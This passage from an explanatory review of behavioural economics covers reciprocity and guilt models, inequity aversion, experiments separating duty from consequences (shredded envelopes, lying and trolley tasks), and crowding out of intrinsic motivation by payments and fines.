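They also note that the model's predictions depend on the unit of currency, because kindness is a pure number and payoffs are amounts of money. Suppose defecting would earn a player an extra 40 cents. If we write the payoffs in dollars, she cooperates, since 0.4 is less than a half. If we write them in cents, the gain is 40 and she defects. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger (2004) measured kindness in money, which keeps it important when the stakes are high, but their model's predictions still depend on the unit.

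Their main contribution was to extend Rabin's approach to games in which players take turns and revise their beliefs about each other's intentions as they go. The extended model can also produce strange results. In the dice experiment's game, suppose the second mover thinks that the first mover expects her to spend 6 points on punishment if he takes 5, and nothing if he takes 6. He would then expect her to end up with 1 point if he takes 5 and 6 points if he takes 6. In this model, taking 6 is therefore the kinder act, and she is justified in punishing him only if he takes 5.

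Such a theory rules some behaviour out, even though it can explain almost anything if we are free to choose the beliefs. When dice make the first mover's choice, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model predicts no rewards or punishments. If somebody forces one player in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate, Rabin's model predicts that the other will defect, because she has no kindness to return. A sufficiently inequity-averse player would instead cooperate to avoid getting ahead.

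The complaint is stronger when people choose freely and nobody records their beliefs. Those beliefs then play much the same part as an unrestricted decision rule did for Armstrong and Mindermann. But experimenters can ask people what they believe about each other, and sometimes change those beliefs, which they can't do with a decision rule.

### Measuring and changing beliefs

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied guilt, which they modelled as the loss of utility from giving someone less than you think he expects. Suppose a guilt-averse player thinks her partner expects an amount m, and she gives him m′. If m′ is less than m, her utility is her own payoff minus θ(m − m′), where θ measures how prone she is to guilt.

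In their main game, player A could end the game at once with 5 dollars for each player, or trust player B. If A trusted her, B could keep 14 and leave him with nothing, or take 10 and roll a die that gave him 12 with probability 5/6, an average of 10. If B thinks A is sure she will roll, keeping the 14 leaves him with 10 less than she thinks he expects, so she rolls if θ is above 0.4. If she thinks he sees only an even chance of her rolling, the shortfall is 5, and she rolls only if θ is above 0.8. Her choice can therefore depend on what she thinks he expects, even though the payoffs stay the same.

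When the players could not communicate, 44% of the Bs rolled. When B could first send A a message, which might include a promise to roll, 67% did. The messages changed none of the payoffs, so a purely outcome-based utility function can't explain the difference. Charness and Dufwenberg also asked the Bs how strongly they thought the As expected them to roll, and the Bs who rolled tended to give higher answers.

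This fits the guilt model, but it does not show that the beliefs caused the choices. People often assume that others think as they do, so a woman who has already decided to roll may expect most people to roll and suppose that A expects it too. She may also have an act-based motive, keeping a promise because she gave her word, whatever A expects.

Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) removed the first of these difficulties by telling people what others expected of them. In dictator and trust games, they asked recipients how much they expected to get, then showed each answer to the person who was about to decide. The recipients did not know that the other person would see their answers, so they had no reason to exaggerate. If people disliked letting others down, they should have given more to those who expected more. But Ellingsen and colleagues found almost no relationship between what recipients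 expected and what they got.

Their design gives better evidence about cause and effect than the earlier correlation did, and it suggests that guilt about disappointing a stranger's expectations is weaker than that correlation implied. Some people may still feel such guilt. They may give more when they learn that the recipient has high hopes, while others find those hopes presumptuous and give less, and the two reactions could cancel out on average. The design also does not show how people feel about expectations they raised themselves by making a promise.

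Experimenters can therefore test a model based on beliefs if they measure or change those beliefs. They still have to assume that people report their own expectations honestly and believe what they are told about other people's. Reciprocity also depends on beliefs about intentions, which are harder to supply. An experimenter can truthfully tell one player that the other expects 4 units, but it is less clear how to truthfully tell her that the other player meant well.

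### Where outcomes are still enough

*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* concludes that outcome-based models typically account well for gifts in the dictator game, rejections and equal offers in the ultimatum game, and cooperation in one-off dilemmas, which are among the best-known findings in this field. The models do much worse at explaining why people tell the truth when lying would earn them more money, or why the wording of the instructions affects their behaviour.

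Most impressively, Fehr and Schmidt's model also predicts when people who care about fairness will accept very unequal results. Suppose two proposers compete to offer a responder part of 10 units, and the responder takes the better offer. The first proposer offers 8. If the second lets him win, she gets nothing, he gets 2 and the responder gets 8. The model averages the penalties for inequality over the other two players, so her utility is −5α. If she offers 9, she keeps 1 and her utility is 1 − 4α − β/2. This is always higher, because β is less than 1. However much she dislikes inequality, she will outbid him, because losing would leave her further behind and would not make the division any fairer.

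Fehr and Schmidt chose values of α and β to match behaviour in ultimatum games, then used the same values to predict behaviour in other bargaining games, markets and social dilemmas. They report that the predictions were surprisingly accurate, which is better evidence than a good fit to each game separately. But Blanco, Engelmann and Normann had the same people play several games, and found that inequality aversion predicted group behaviour better than individual behaviour. A model can correctly predict the proportion of generous people in two games even if it wrongly predicts which people will be generous.

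A purely outcome-based model may be good enough for forecasting how often people will reject an offer as long as the proposers' alternatives stay the same, because the estimated α will include any resentment that those alternatives usually cause. The forecasts become unreliable when the alternatives change, because the estimate depends on them. An observer who applied the formula to the 8/2 offers alone would infer that α was above 1/3 for 44% of the 45 responders if the alternative had been 5/5, but for 9% of the same people if it had been 10/0.

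## Experiments that separate acts from their consequences

Immanuel Kant held that you must not lie even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. The duty concerns the lie itself, whatever happens to the friend, so it is an act-based motive. Ordinary experiments rarely detect such motives, because an act and its results usually change together. A dictator who gives a stranger 4 units also makes the stranger 4 units richer, so her choice looks the same whether she cares about the act of giving or about the stranger's gain.

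Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, separate acts from their consequences by making it uncertain whether a choice will take effect. A person writes down how much she wants to give and seals the paper in an envelope. With a known probability π, the experimenters open the envelope and do what she wrote. Otherwise they shred it unread and divide the money as they had decided beforehand. A shredded decision has no effect on anyone's money, and only the person who made it knows what it was.

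### Why the probability should not matter

It may seem that anyone would be more generous with money she will probably never have to pay. But if the chance of paying halves, so does the chance that the gift arrives. Let u(d) be the value she puts on the results of giving d, and z the value she puts on the fixed division. If she maximises expected utility, she chooses d to make

πu(d) + (1 − π)z

as large as possible. Her choice affects only u(d), so the same gift is best at every probability above zero.

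People often violate expected utility theory, so Chen and Schonger rely on a weaker assumption called first-order stochastic dominance. A person satisfies it if she always prefers a gamble that gives her a better chance of doing well, by her own ranking of the outcomes.

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Social preferences or sacred values?*, prove the result in two steps. Suppose that at some probability she is willing to write 1 when she could have written 4. If she preferred the results of giving 4, she would have written 4, because doing so would improve what happens when the envelope is opened and change nothing when it is shredded. She must therefore like the results of giving 1 at least as much, so writing 1 is at least as good a gamble as writing 4 at every other probability too.

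The proof also covers people who systematically misjudge odds. Someone who treats a 3 in 16 chance as 1 in 3 can still satisfy the assumption, so she should write the same amount as before.

Someone who puts duty strictly first won't change her gift either. In Chen and Schonger's account, she ranks options by how well they fulfil her duty and uses consequences only to break ties. If her duty is to give at least 4 and she would otherwise keep her money, she writes 4 at every probability. A constant gift could therefore come from a pure consequentialist or a strict Kantian. The design detects only people who trade duty off against consequences.

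Suppose a woman has 10 units, and her utility is the money she keeps plus 2√d, where d is the amount she writes down. The second term counts even if nobody opens the envelope. Her expected utility is

π(10 − d) + 2√d + a term that her choice does not affect.

Writing down slightly more costs her π per unit in expected money and gains her 1/√d per unit, so her best choice is d = 1/π². She writes down 1 if the decision is certain to count, 4 if the probability is 1/2 and 9 if it is 1/3. If the square root instead applies to what the recipient actually gets from her, the gain is also multiplied by π, and she always writes down 1.

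Her gift rises as the probability falls because her duty requires more than she would otherwise give. If it required less, her gift would fall with the probability, and if it required the same amount, her gift would stay constant. Chen and Schonger also show that the gift can rise or fall when duty and money interact in the utility function. A change in either direction contradicts the claim that people care only about consequences, but attributing a rise to a demanding duty requires further assumptions.

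### Envelopes in Zurich and bonuses online

In the laboratory study, 264 people aged 18 to 30 decided how much of 20 Swiss francs (10 in one classroom session) to give to Doctors Without Borders. Chen and Schonger demonstrated the shredder and opened its bin so that everyone could check that it destroyed paper. A wheel with 16 numbers then determined which decisions would count. Each person was given only one chance of their decision counting, either 15 in 16 or 3 in 16, so nobody could feel that they were supposed to give more in one case than in the other.

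The experimenters know only what was in the 71 envelopes they opened, but these should be representative because the wheel chose which ones to open. The average gift was 25% of the money when the decision would probably count and 38% when it probably would not. The difference is significant only at the 10% level in a regression, but a test comparing medians gives a p-value of 0.04.

The online study had 902 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Most participants were from the United States and India. After transcribing three paragraphs, they could share a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross. The probability that their decision would count was 100%, 67%, 33%, 5% or 1%.

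People gave an average of 18% of the bonus when their decision was certain to count, and 27% when it had a 1% chance of counting. Chen and Schonger's headline figure of a 33% increase comes from a line fitted through all five groups. The line falls by 7.2 percentage points as the probability goes from 0 to 1, and the average gift overall was 23%. The slope is significant at the 5% level, or at the 10% level after adjusting for people's characteristics and for what the Red Cross would otherwise receive. The probability explains less than 1% of the variation in gifts, so most of the differences between people's gifts have other causes.

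Chen and Schonger see a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Bergstrom and colleagues (2009) found that people were less likely to join a bone marrow registry if they came from ethnic groups whose members were more likely to be called on to donate. Signing up may feel like the right thing to do, and people who will probably never be called risk less by doing it. But people who sign up can still change their minds, and researchers did not assign the probabilities at random, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

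### Other reasons to give more

A person might care about how much the charity can expect to receive. She would then violate the dominance assumption, much like a parent who doesn't mind which child gets the last sweet but insists on tossing a fair coin to decide. Suppose her utility is the money she expects to keep plus 2√m, where m is the amount the charity can expect. If the charity gets nothing when the envelope is shredded, she writes larger amounts to compensate as her gift becomes less likely to arrive. If the charity gets all 10 units when the envelope is shredded, she writes less, because it can already expect a good amount without her gift.

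| What she cares about besides her own money | π = 1 | π = 1/2 | π = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets from her | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A strict duty to give at least 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The amount she writes down | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| What the charity can expect, if it otherwise gets 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What the charity can expect, if it otherwise gets 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Chen and Schonger therefore varied what the charity would get if the decision did not count. In Zurich, gifts rose from 28% to 40% when it would otherwise get nothing, and from 20% to 34% when it would otherwise get everything. This explanation predicts a decrease in the second case. The online results are similar, but among the 271 people whose whole bonus would otherwise go to the Red Cross, the slope was 6.4 points with a standard error of 4.6. These results are good evidence that people were not simply aiming at an expected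 amount, but weak evidence for duty, since a slope of zero would also fit the online data.

People may also think less carefully about a decision that will probably not count, and fall back on a simple rule such as giving half. If so, they should decide faster at low probabilities. In Zurich, people spent about the same time on the decision at both probabilities. Online, Chen and Schonger could measure only the length of the whole session, which was shorter when the decision was certain to count, although under this explanation it should have been longer. Gifts were also unrelated to time spent. But time is a crude measure of thought, particularly online, where it includes the transcription.

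Wanting to impress the experimenter can't easily explain the Zurich result, because the experimenter never sees a shredded decision. Participants look generous only if he opens the envelope, so the expected value of looking generous falls with π, like that of any other consequence, as long as he judges a given gift the same way at every probability. The online study was larger but controlled less well for this motive, because the experimenters saw every choice. When the chance of paying was 1%, a participant could look generous to them at almost no expected cost, so the online result might reflect a wish to impress them instead of duty.

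Shredding the decision does not rule out self-image as a motive. The woman with 10 units knows what she wrote, and if writing 9 lets her think well of herself, she gets that benefit whether or not anyone reads it. A self-image term could replace 2√d in her utility function and predict exactly the same gifts. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from Kantian duty in principle, because economists usually model self-image as an investment with long-term benefits, whereas duty is not an investment. But their experiments do not separate the two. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, note that in models of self-signalling, where people learn about themselves from their own choices, even consequentialists can behave like Kantians.

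### Putting a number on duty

Chen and Schonger use the online data to estimate how people trade money off against duty. In their simpler model, everyone has the same utility function,

wπ(1 − d) − (b − d)²,

where d is the share given, b the share that duty asks for and w the weight on money. The best choice is d = b − wπ/2. The estimates are about 0.25 for b and 0.14 for w, so the model predicts a gift of 18% when the decision is certain to count and 25% when it almost never does. The actual averages were 18% and 27%.

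The article describes 0.14 as the weight on duty, but the formula fits the data only if 0.14 is the weight on money. This weight does not mean that money accounts for 14% of the decision, because one term in the formula is a share and the other is the square of a share.

A second model replaces the concern for money with Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. Chen and Schonger find that, over the range of α and β that Fehr and Schmidt consider plausible, the data contradict any model that combines this formula, a single ideal gift and some positive weight on consequences. They conclude that people's motives were largely act-based. But gifts changed with the probability, which would not happen if consequences had no weight. The inequality formula or the assumption of a single ideal gift seems more likely to be wrong. Andreoni and Miller's students had very different patterns of giving, which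 is another reason to doubt a model that treats everyone as alike.

The results also matter for how economists measure generosity. Many experiments, like Andreoni and Miller's, pay out only one of several choices at random. In theirs, each choice had roughly a 10% chance of counting. If Chen and Schonger are right, people in such experiments give more than they would if every choice counted. The students' gifts might therefore overstate how much they would give in a single decision that was certain to count. Their consistency would not be in doubt, since all the tasks in a session had the same chance of counting.

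### Refusing a useful lie

Bénabou and colleagues test for act-based motives by holding the results fixed and changing what a person must do to bring them about. In their baseline task, a participant chooses between giving 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer and 2 euros to another participant, and her pay is the same either way. In this task, 93% of participants chose the charity.

In the lying game, another participant, the receiver, chooses between two options. Option A sends the same 15 euros to the charity, and option B gives the same 2 euros to the receiver. The receiver knows only what the sender tells him. The sender can say truthfully that B pays him more, or falsely that A does. The experimenters tell the sender that over 90% of receivers follow the message, and that the receiver will never find out whether it was true.

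Of the 548 participants in the main analysis, all of whom had preferred the donation in the baseline task, 39% refused to lie. If they had cared only about who got how much money, nearly all would have sent the false message. Apart from the small chance that a receiver ignores the message, this comparison needs no assumptions about how people handle probabilities. Explaining the refusals by consequences would require counting the receiver's false belief as a harm in itself, although he never discovers it and it costs him only 2 euros.

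Confusion seems unlikely to be the main reason. Another 122 people played a version in which the true message led to the donation, and 88% sent that message.

A participant may also refuse to lie because she wants the experimenters to think she is honest, even though her choice is anonymous. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) examined this motive in *Preferences for Truth-Telling*. They combined data from 90 studies in which people privately observed something random, such as a die roll, and earned more money for some reports than for others. The experimenters could not identify individual liars, but they could compare all the reports with what chance would produce. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

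Abeler and colleagues then worked out what many models of truth-telling predict and ran new experiments to compare them. In one test, they varied whether the experimenter could see the true outcome. A person who dislikes only the act of lying should report the same number either way, whereas one who wants to seem honest should be more truthful when the experimenter can check. They concluded that a preference for being honest and a preference for being seen as honest together best explain the evidence.

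This supports Chen and Schonger's view that something beyond the division of money matters. It also suggests that some of the 39% might have lied if not even the experimenters could have known. An envelope that may be shredded removes most of the concern about experimenters knowing, but Bénabou and colleagues recorded every message.

### What if everyone did the same?

Kant also proposed testing a rule of conduct by asking whether you could want everyone to follow it. Economists have turned this idea into a utility function, which Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) call *Homo moralis*. A person with this utility function gives some weight to her actual payoff and some to the payoff she would get if the other player used the same strategy as she does. In their model of evolution, this mixture of self-interest and Kantian concern is stable.

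Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimate this weight alongside inequity aversion. Leaving out reciprocity, which they add later, the utility function is

U = (1 − κ) × own payoff − α × shortfall − β × lead + κ × own payoff if both used her strategy,

where every payoff is an average over what might happen. The α and β terms are Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for being behind and ahead, and κ is the Kantian weight.

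A dictator game can't reveal κ. Suppose two people are equally likely to be the dictator, and one of them plans to keep x and give y if she gets the role. If both followed her plan, she would receive x half the time and y half the time. Leaving out inequity aversion and anything her plan does not affect, her utility is

½(1 − κ)x + ½κ(x + y) = ½(x + κy).

An altruist who values the stranger's money at κ times her own has the same ranking, so the two will make the same gift in every dictator game.

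Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore use games in which one player moves after the other. In one of their trust games, the first player can invest or stop, which leaves each player with 30 points. If she invests, the second player can keep 90 and leave her with 10, or share, which gives each of them R points. If she expects him to keep the 90 and cares only about actual results, she should ignore R, because she does not expect anyone to receive it.

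If she has a Kantian concern and would share in his place, R affects her choice even though she never expects to receive it. Suppose κ is 0.25 and she doesn't mind being behind. Investing lowers her payoff by 20 points when she moves first, or 10 on average over the two roles, and weighting that loss by 1 − κ gives 7.5. If both players followed her plan, investing would raise her payoff from 30 to R, and this gain has weight κ. The weighted gain is 5 when R is 50, which is less than 7.5, so she stops. It is 10 when R is 70, so she invests.

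In the experiment, 136 people at Tilburg University faced 18 games: six trust games, six ultimatum games and six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first. Each person said what she would do in both roles and what she thought others would do, and could earn money for accurate predictions. Asking about beliefs is essential because someone who wrongly expects others to act as she does could otherwise look like a Kantian.

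For 24 people, the method gave implausibly large values for at least one parameter. Among the other 112, κ varied widely, with a mean of 0.13 and a median of 0.10. When van Leeuwen and Alger sorted people into two or three types, every type combined some Kantian concern with a dislike of being behind, being ahead or both. Adding reciprocity to the model changed the estimates of inequity aversion but hardly affected those of κ.

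These estimates assume that people follow the Boltzmann rule, with noise that does not depend on their motives. They also assume that the utility function includes every motive that makes people respond to payoffs they do not expect. If some participants find investing more attractive just because the numbers on the screen are larger, the estimate of Kantian morality may include that effect.

### Is there a general sense of duty?

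Bénabou and colleagues used the lying game and five other situations in which people had to do something objectionable, or break a rule, to get what was arguably the better result. One was a version of the trolley problem, a standard moral dilemma in which you can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In their version, real donations paid for tuberculosis treatment, and redirecting a donation would save three lives on average and lose one.

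| Situation | What the better result required | Share who refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | Paying 2 euros to someone who would then trigger a larger donation | 20% |
| Trolley problem | Redirecting treatment, so that one patient dies and three live | 22% |
| Group donation | Giving up a purely symbolic choice for a donation that others had already cancelled | 32% |
| Traffic lights | Walking a figure through red lights on a screen to keep more of one's own money | 37% |
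| Lie | Sending a false message | 39% |
| Statement | Anonymously declaring support for the destruction of the environment | 44% |

If some people generally followed rules and others generally looked to results, a person who refused in one situation should be more likely to refuse in another. But the highest correlation between any two situations was 0.19, and some were slightly negative. About 10% of participants never refused, 27% refused once and 50% refused two or three times. If each person's six choices had been independent, the refusal rates in the table would give about 9%, 28% and 55%.

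Careless answers don't explain this. The same people were fairly consistent in tasks that set their own money against someone else's, where most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4. They also faced the tuberculosis dilemma and the original trolley problem a week apart, and those answers had a correlation of 0.50. So people seem to have reasonably stable views about a particular dilemma, but their view of one does little to predict their view of another.

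Bénabou and colleagues infer that the principle people follow depends on the context, and that people may have no fixed preference for rules over results. But a person could have several stable, unrelated duties. She might never tell a lie and see nothing wrong with paying a bribe. Repeating each of the other situations, as the researchers did with the trolley problem, would help show which account is right.

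Capraro (2025) objects in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"* that the life-saving dilemma may misrepresent Kant, and that the apparent instability may depend on which dilemmas the experimenters chose. Both objections seem fair. Kant forbids treating people merely as a means, and it isn't obvious that someone who moves a donation to where it saves more lives is using the patient who loses it. People who wait at a red light on a screen may be obeying the experimenter more than following a moral duty.

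These results can be reconciled with van Leeuwen and Alger's finding that every type of person has some Kantian concern, because the experiments measure different things. In the lying game, the sender's own pay never changes, so the Kantian term in van Leeuwen and Alger's formula gives her no reason to tell the truth. In Chen and Schonger's experiment, the term would not make gifts vary with the chance that the decision counts, because the payoff from everyone giving 4 units is also worth less when that chance is low. A person could therefore have a κ of 1 and still look like a pure consequentialist in the Zurich experiment.

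Bénabou and colleagues also varied whether choices had real effects. In the tuberculosis dilemma, 21% refused to redirect the donation when the choice was hypothetical and 24% refused when it had a 10% chance of being carried out, a difference that is not statistically significant. If people weighed a duty not to cause a death against the number of lives saved, refusals should have been more common in the hypothetical version, where refusing did not reduce the number of lives saved. In a similar task, where participants chose between money for themselves and the life-saving donation, making the consequences real changed behaviour drastically. Chen and Schonger's result may therefore depend on the giver's own money being at stake, and might not extend to conflicts between a duty and other people's welfare.

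## Experiments that separate intrinsic from extrinsic motives

Suppose a man gives blood twice a year, and his employer gives him a day off each time. If he only wants the day off, he will stop donating when his employer stops giving him days off. If he only wants his colleagues to admire him, he will stop when they can no longer find out. If he has an intrinsic motive strong enough to outweigh the inconvenience, he will carry on in both cases.

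Experimenters can also add a reward. Someone who already prefers giving blood to staying at home should prefer it even more if the clinic pays him 7 dollars, because the payment improves only that option. So a payment cannot make him stop unless it changes something besides his income, such as what he believes, how he looks to others or what he enjoys. The assumption that it changes nothing else is an exclusion restriction, and it sometimes fails. When a payment reduces the behaviour it rewards, economists call the effect crowding out. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) cites an experiment in which schoolchildren collecting for charity raised less money when the experimenters paid them according to how much they raised.

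### Paying people to solve puzzles

Edward Deci published the first well-known experiments on crowding out in 1971, in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. Most psychologists at the time expected that rewarding a behaviour would increase it, and that it would return to its old level once the rewards stopped. Deci predicted that it would fall below that level, because people paid for something they enjoy come to see the money as their reason for doing it.

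*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes Deci's experiment on intrinsic motivation. Twenty-four people worked on a three-dimensional puzzle in three sessions. In the second session, Deci paid the experimental group, half of the participants, 1 dollar for each puzzle they solved. He paid nobody in the first and third sessions. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for a few minutes, and participants could continue with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked. Deci secretly timed how long they spent on the puzzles during this break as his measure of intrinsic motivation.

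The people Deci had paid spent much less of their free time on the puzzles in the third session than in the first. The unpaid group's time fell by less, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. In a second experiment, Deci paid one of two teams at a student newspaper 50 cents for each headline they wrote. After the payments stopped, that team hardly got any faster, while the unpaid team kept improving. There were only two teams of four, so almost any other difference between them could explain this. In a third experiment, he replaced the money with praise, and the people he praised kept their interest while the others lost some.

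Ryan and colleagues admit that these experiments were small and far from definitive. Calder (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, raised several problems with Deci's methods. The first result also has a simple rival explanation. Deci told the paid group that the budget had run out, so they may have put the puzzle down because they felt cheated of their pay.

Later experiments have not settled the matter for everyone. Cameron and Pierce pooled the evidence in 1994 and concluded that rewards do very little harm. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (1999) and found clear harm. Rewards for taking part in an activity reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28, while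 praise increased that time. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), they called the 1994 review seriously flawed. They were defending their own theory, but the pattern across types of reward is harder to dismiss than a single small experiment.

These studies mostly concern interest and enjoyment. People can do what they think is right without enjoying it, so we need separate evidence on how money affects normative motives.

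### A fine for late parents

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa that closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four made no change. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

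| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine and stayed at that level after the fine ended. If the fine had only added a cost, lateness should have fallen when the fine began and risen again when it ended.

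The first of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations involves no moral motives. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that a centre would eventually expel their child if they were late too often. The fine led them to think that nothing worse would happen. Cancelling it did not remove that information, so parents had no reason to become punctual again.

The second explanation is that parents had been punctual because they did not want to exploit a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. The price was low, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. They concede that using three norms to explain three facts is inelegant, and that they cannot rule out either explanation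 with their data.

They find some support for the second in another of their experiments, in which people answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who had been told nothing about payment for answers. Such a tiny payment seems unlikely to have given them any reassuring information.

Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the design in ten centres in an unpublished follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), and recorded each family's lateness. They made changes that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had suggested, and the managers agreed to let him call and ask about the study. Lateness again rose under the fine, and this time it was significantly higher after the fine ended than while it was in force. It rose most in families that had often been late before. This is useful confirmation, though it comes from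 the same researchers.

In an online survey, by contrast, fines made Americans who imagined themselves in the parents' position less willing to come late, but only while the fines were in place. A survey cannot reproduce facing a tired teacher, so this is a weak test of what happened in Haifa. Lateness also did not increase in a French city that fined late parents. But the city charged more for longer delays and to richer parents, explained the burden on staff, and kept expulsion as a last resort. Parents there could not infer that a fine was the worst that could happen, and they had less reason to see it as an ordinary price, so the result is consistent with both of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations.

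### How a payment can spoil the signal

Bénabou and Tirole propose a mechanism in which payment leaves the intrinsic motive intact. People want others to think they do good for its own sake, and payment makes this harder to believe.

Suppose a person contributes an amount a to a good cause and receives a payment y for each unit. Let v be how much she values each unit she contributes for its own sake, m how much she values money, and C(a) the cost of her effort. Her utility is

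U = (v + my)a − C(a) + μE(v|a,y) − νE(m|a,y).

E(v|a,y) is other people's estimate of her intrinsic motive after seeing her contribution and the payment, and E(m|a,y) is their estimate of her greed. The numbers μ and ν measure how much she cares about these two estimates, and both grow as her behaviour becomes more visible.

As a simple example, suppose that ν is 0 and the cost is a²/2, so that the marginal cost of contributing is a. Suppose also that v and m are independent and normally distributed in the population, with means of 4 and 1 and the same variance, and that μ is 4 for everyone.

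Without payment, people contribute different amounts only because their intrinsic motives differ. When someone contributes one unit more than average, observers raise their estimate of v by a full unit, which is worth 4 to her. With a payment of 1 per unit, she might be contributing more because she cares more about the cause or about money, so observers raise their estimate by only half a unit. With a payment of 2, differences in greed affect contributions twice as much, and the estimate rises by only a fifth of a unit. With a payment of y, it rises by 1/(1 + y²).

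She contributes until the cost of another unit equals everything she gains from it, so the average contribution is 4 + y + 4/(1 + y²).

| Payment per unit | Intrinsic value | Value of the payment | Value of the reputation | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

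A modest payment reduces contributions because the contributor loses more in reputation than she gains in money. A large enough payment makes up for that loss. Her intrinsic motive is worth 4 throughout. If she also minds looking greedy, even the smallest payment can reduce contributions, and in this example it does whenever ν is above 1.

Bénabou and Tirole apply the model to an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people whether they would join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of women and 28% of men agreed. With a payment of about 7 dollars, 30% of women and 37% of men agreed, though the change for men was not significant. When people could pass the money on to a cancer charity, 53% of women and 33% of men agreed. The model fits these results if women care more than men about seeming compassionate, because giving the money away lets the donation signal compassion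 again. But Bénabou and Tirole chose that assumption knowing the results, and each percentage is based on only about 40 people on average.

### Is the motive gone or only hidden?

On Deci's account, payment weakens the intrinsic motive itself, so v falls. On Bénabou and Tirole's, v stays the same, but payment changes what other people think of the person being paid. We can separate the two accounts by paying people in private, so that the payment can't harm their reputation. People should then do more if Bénabou and Tirole are right, but may still do less if Deci is right.

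In a 2009 experiment, Ariely, Bracha and Meier asked people to work at a simple task to earn money for charity. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (Graf, Merz and colleagues, 2021) reports that people worked harder if they also earned money for themselves and others could not see this. If others could see it, the extra money had no effect or made them work less. This supports the reputation account for charitable work.

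A second test is whether behaviour recovers after the payment ends. A spoiled reputation should recover as soon as everyone knows that people are no longer paid, whereas a weakened motive should stay weak for a while. Deci's puzzle results favour his own account, because participants still played less in the third session, when nobody was paying them and they believed they were alone. Haifa is harder to classify. Parents who had been punctual to seem considerate, and stopped under the fine, could have started again once it was gone. But Bénabou and Tirole's model allows a group to settle into either of two norms, and a temporary fine might have moved parents from one to the other.

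The two accounts become much harder to separate if people also judge themselves. Bénabou and Tirole point out that their equation works equally well if the observer is the same person later, who remembers what she did but not exactly why. A man who remembers solving puzzles for a dollar each may conclude that he never liked them much. The payment may have destroyed his interest or left him mistaken about an interest he still has, and his behaviour in the third session is the same either way. An experimenter might learn something by reminding him how long he had played before anyone paid him, but if he then returned to the puzzles, the reminder could have revived his interest as easily as it corrected his belief.

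A payment might also carry information. Bénabou and Tirole's earlier work shows that people can infer from a generous reward that a task is unpleasant, since people aren't usually paid to do things they enjoy. This inference would produce Deci's results without any change in motives or reputation. Similarly, parents in Haifa may have inferred from the fine that the centres were lenient.

### Hiding a selfish choice

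Observers can affect behaviour without paying anyone. Bénabou and Tirole cite research by Patricia Funk on the introduction of postal voting in Switzerland. Voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer tell who had voted. Overall turnout did not rise, and in small communities it fell.

James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, tested how the wish to look fair affects giving by letting dictators hide selfish choices. Each dictator divided 20 dollars with another person, but a computer sometimes overrode the decision. When it did, the recipient got nothing in one condition and 1 dollar in another. Recipients knew how likely this was, but those who got the computer's amount could not tell whether the dictator or the computer had chosen it.

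A dictator who cares only about the money each person ends up with should ignore the computer, for the same reason she should ignore the shredder in Chen and Schonger's envelope experiment. But as the computer became more likely to intervene, fewer dictators gave half and more gave exactly the amount it might have imposed. When that amount was 1 dollar, they tended to give 1 dollar. Greater greed or carelessness would not explain why they chose that amount instead of nothing, so this is strong evidence that some dictators wanted to avoid blame. In Chen and Schonger's experiment, gifts rose as the decision became less likely to count, but a stingy giver could not blame her decision on anyone else.

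Even when a double-blind procedure hides their choices, dictators still give something on average, but these gifts do not necessarily show how much they care about the recipient.

### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, 2007) gave reason to doubt this. In its basic game, a dictator chose either $6 for herself and $1 for the other person, or $5 for each. Of the 19 dictators, 14 (74%) chose the equal split.

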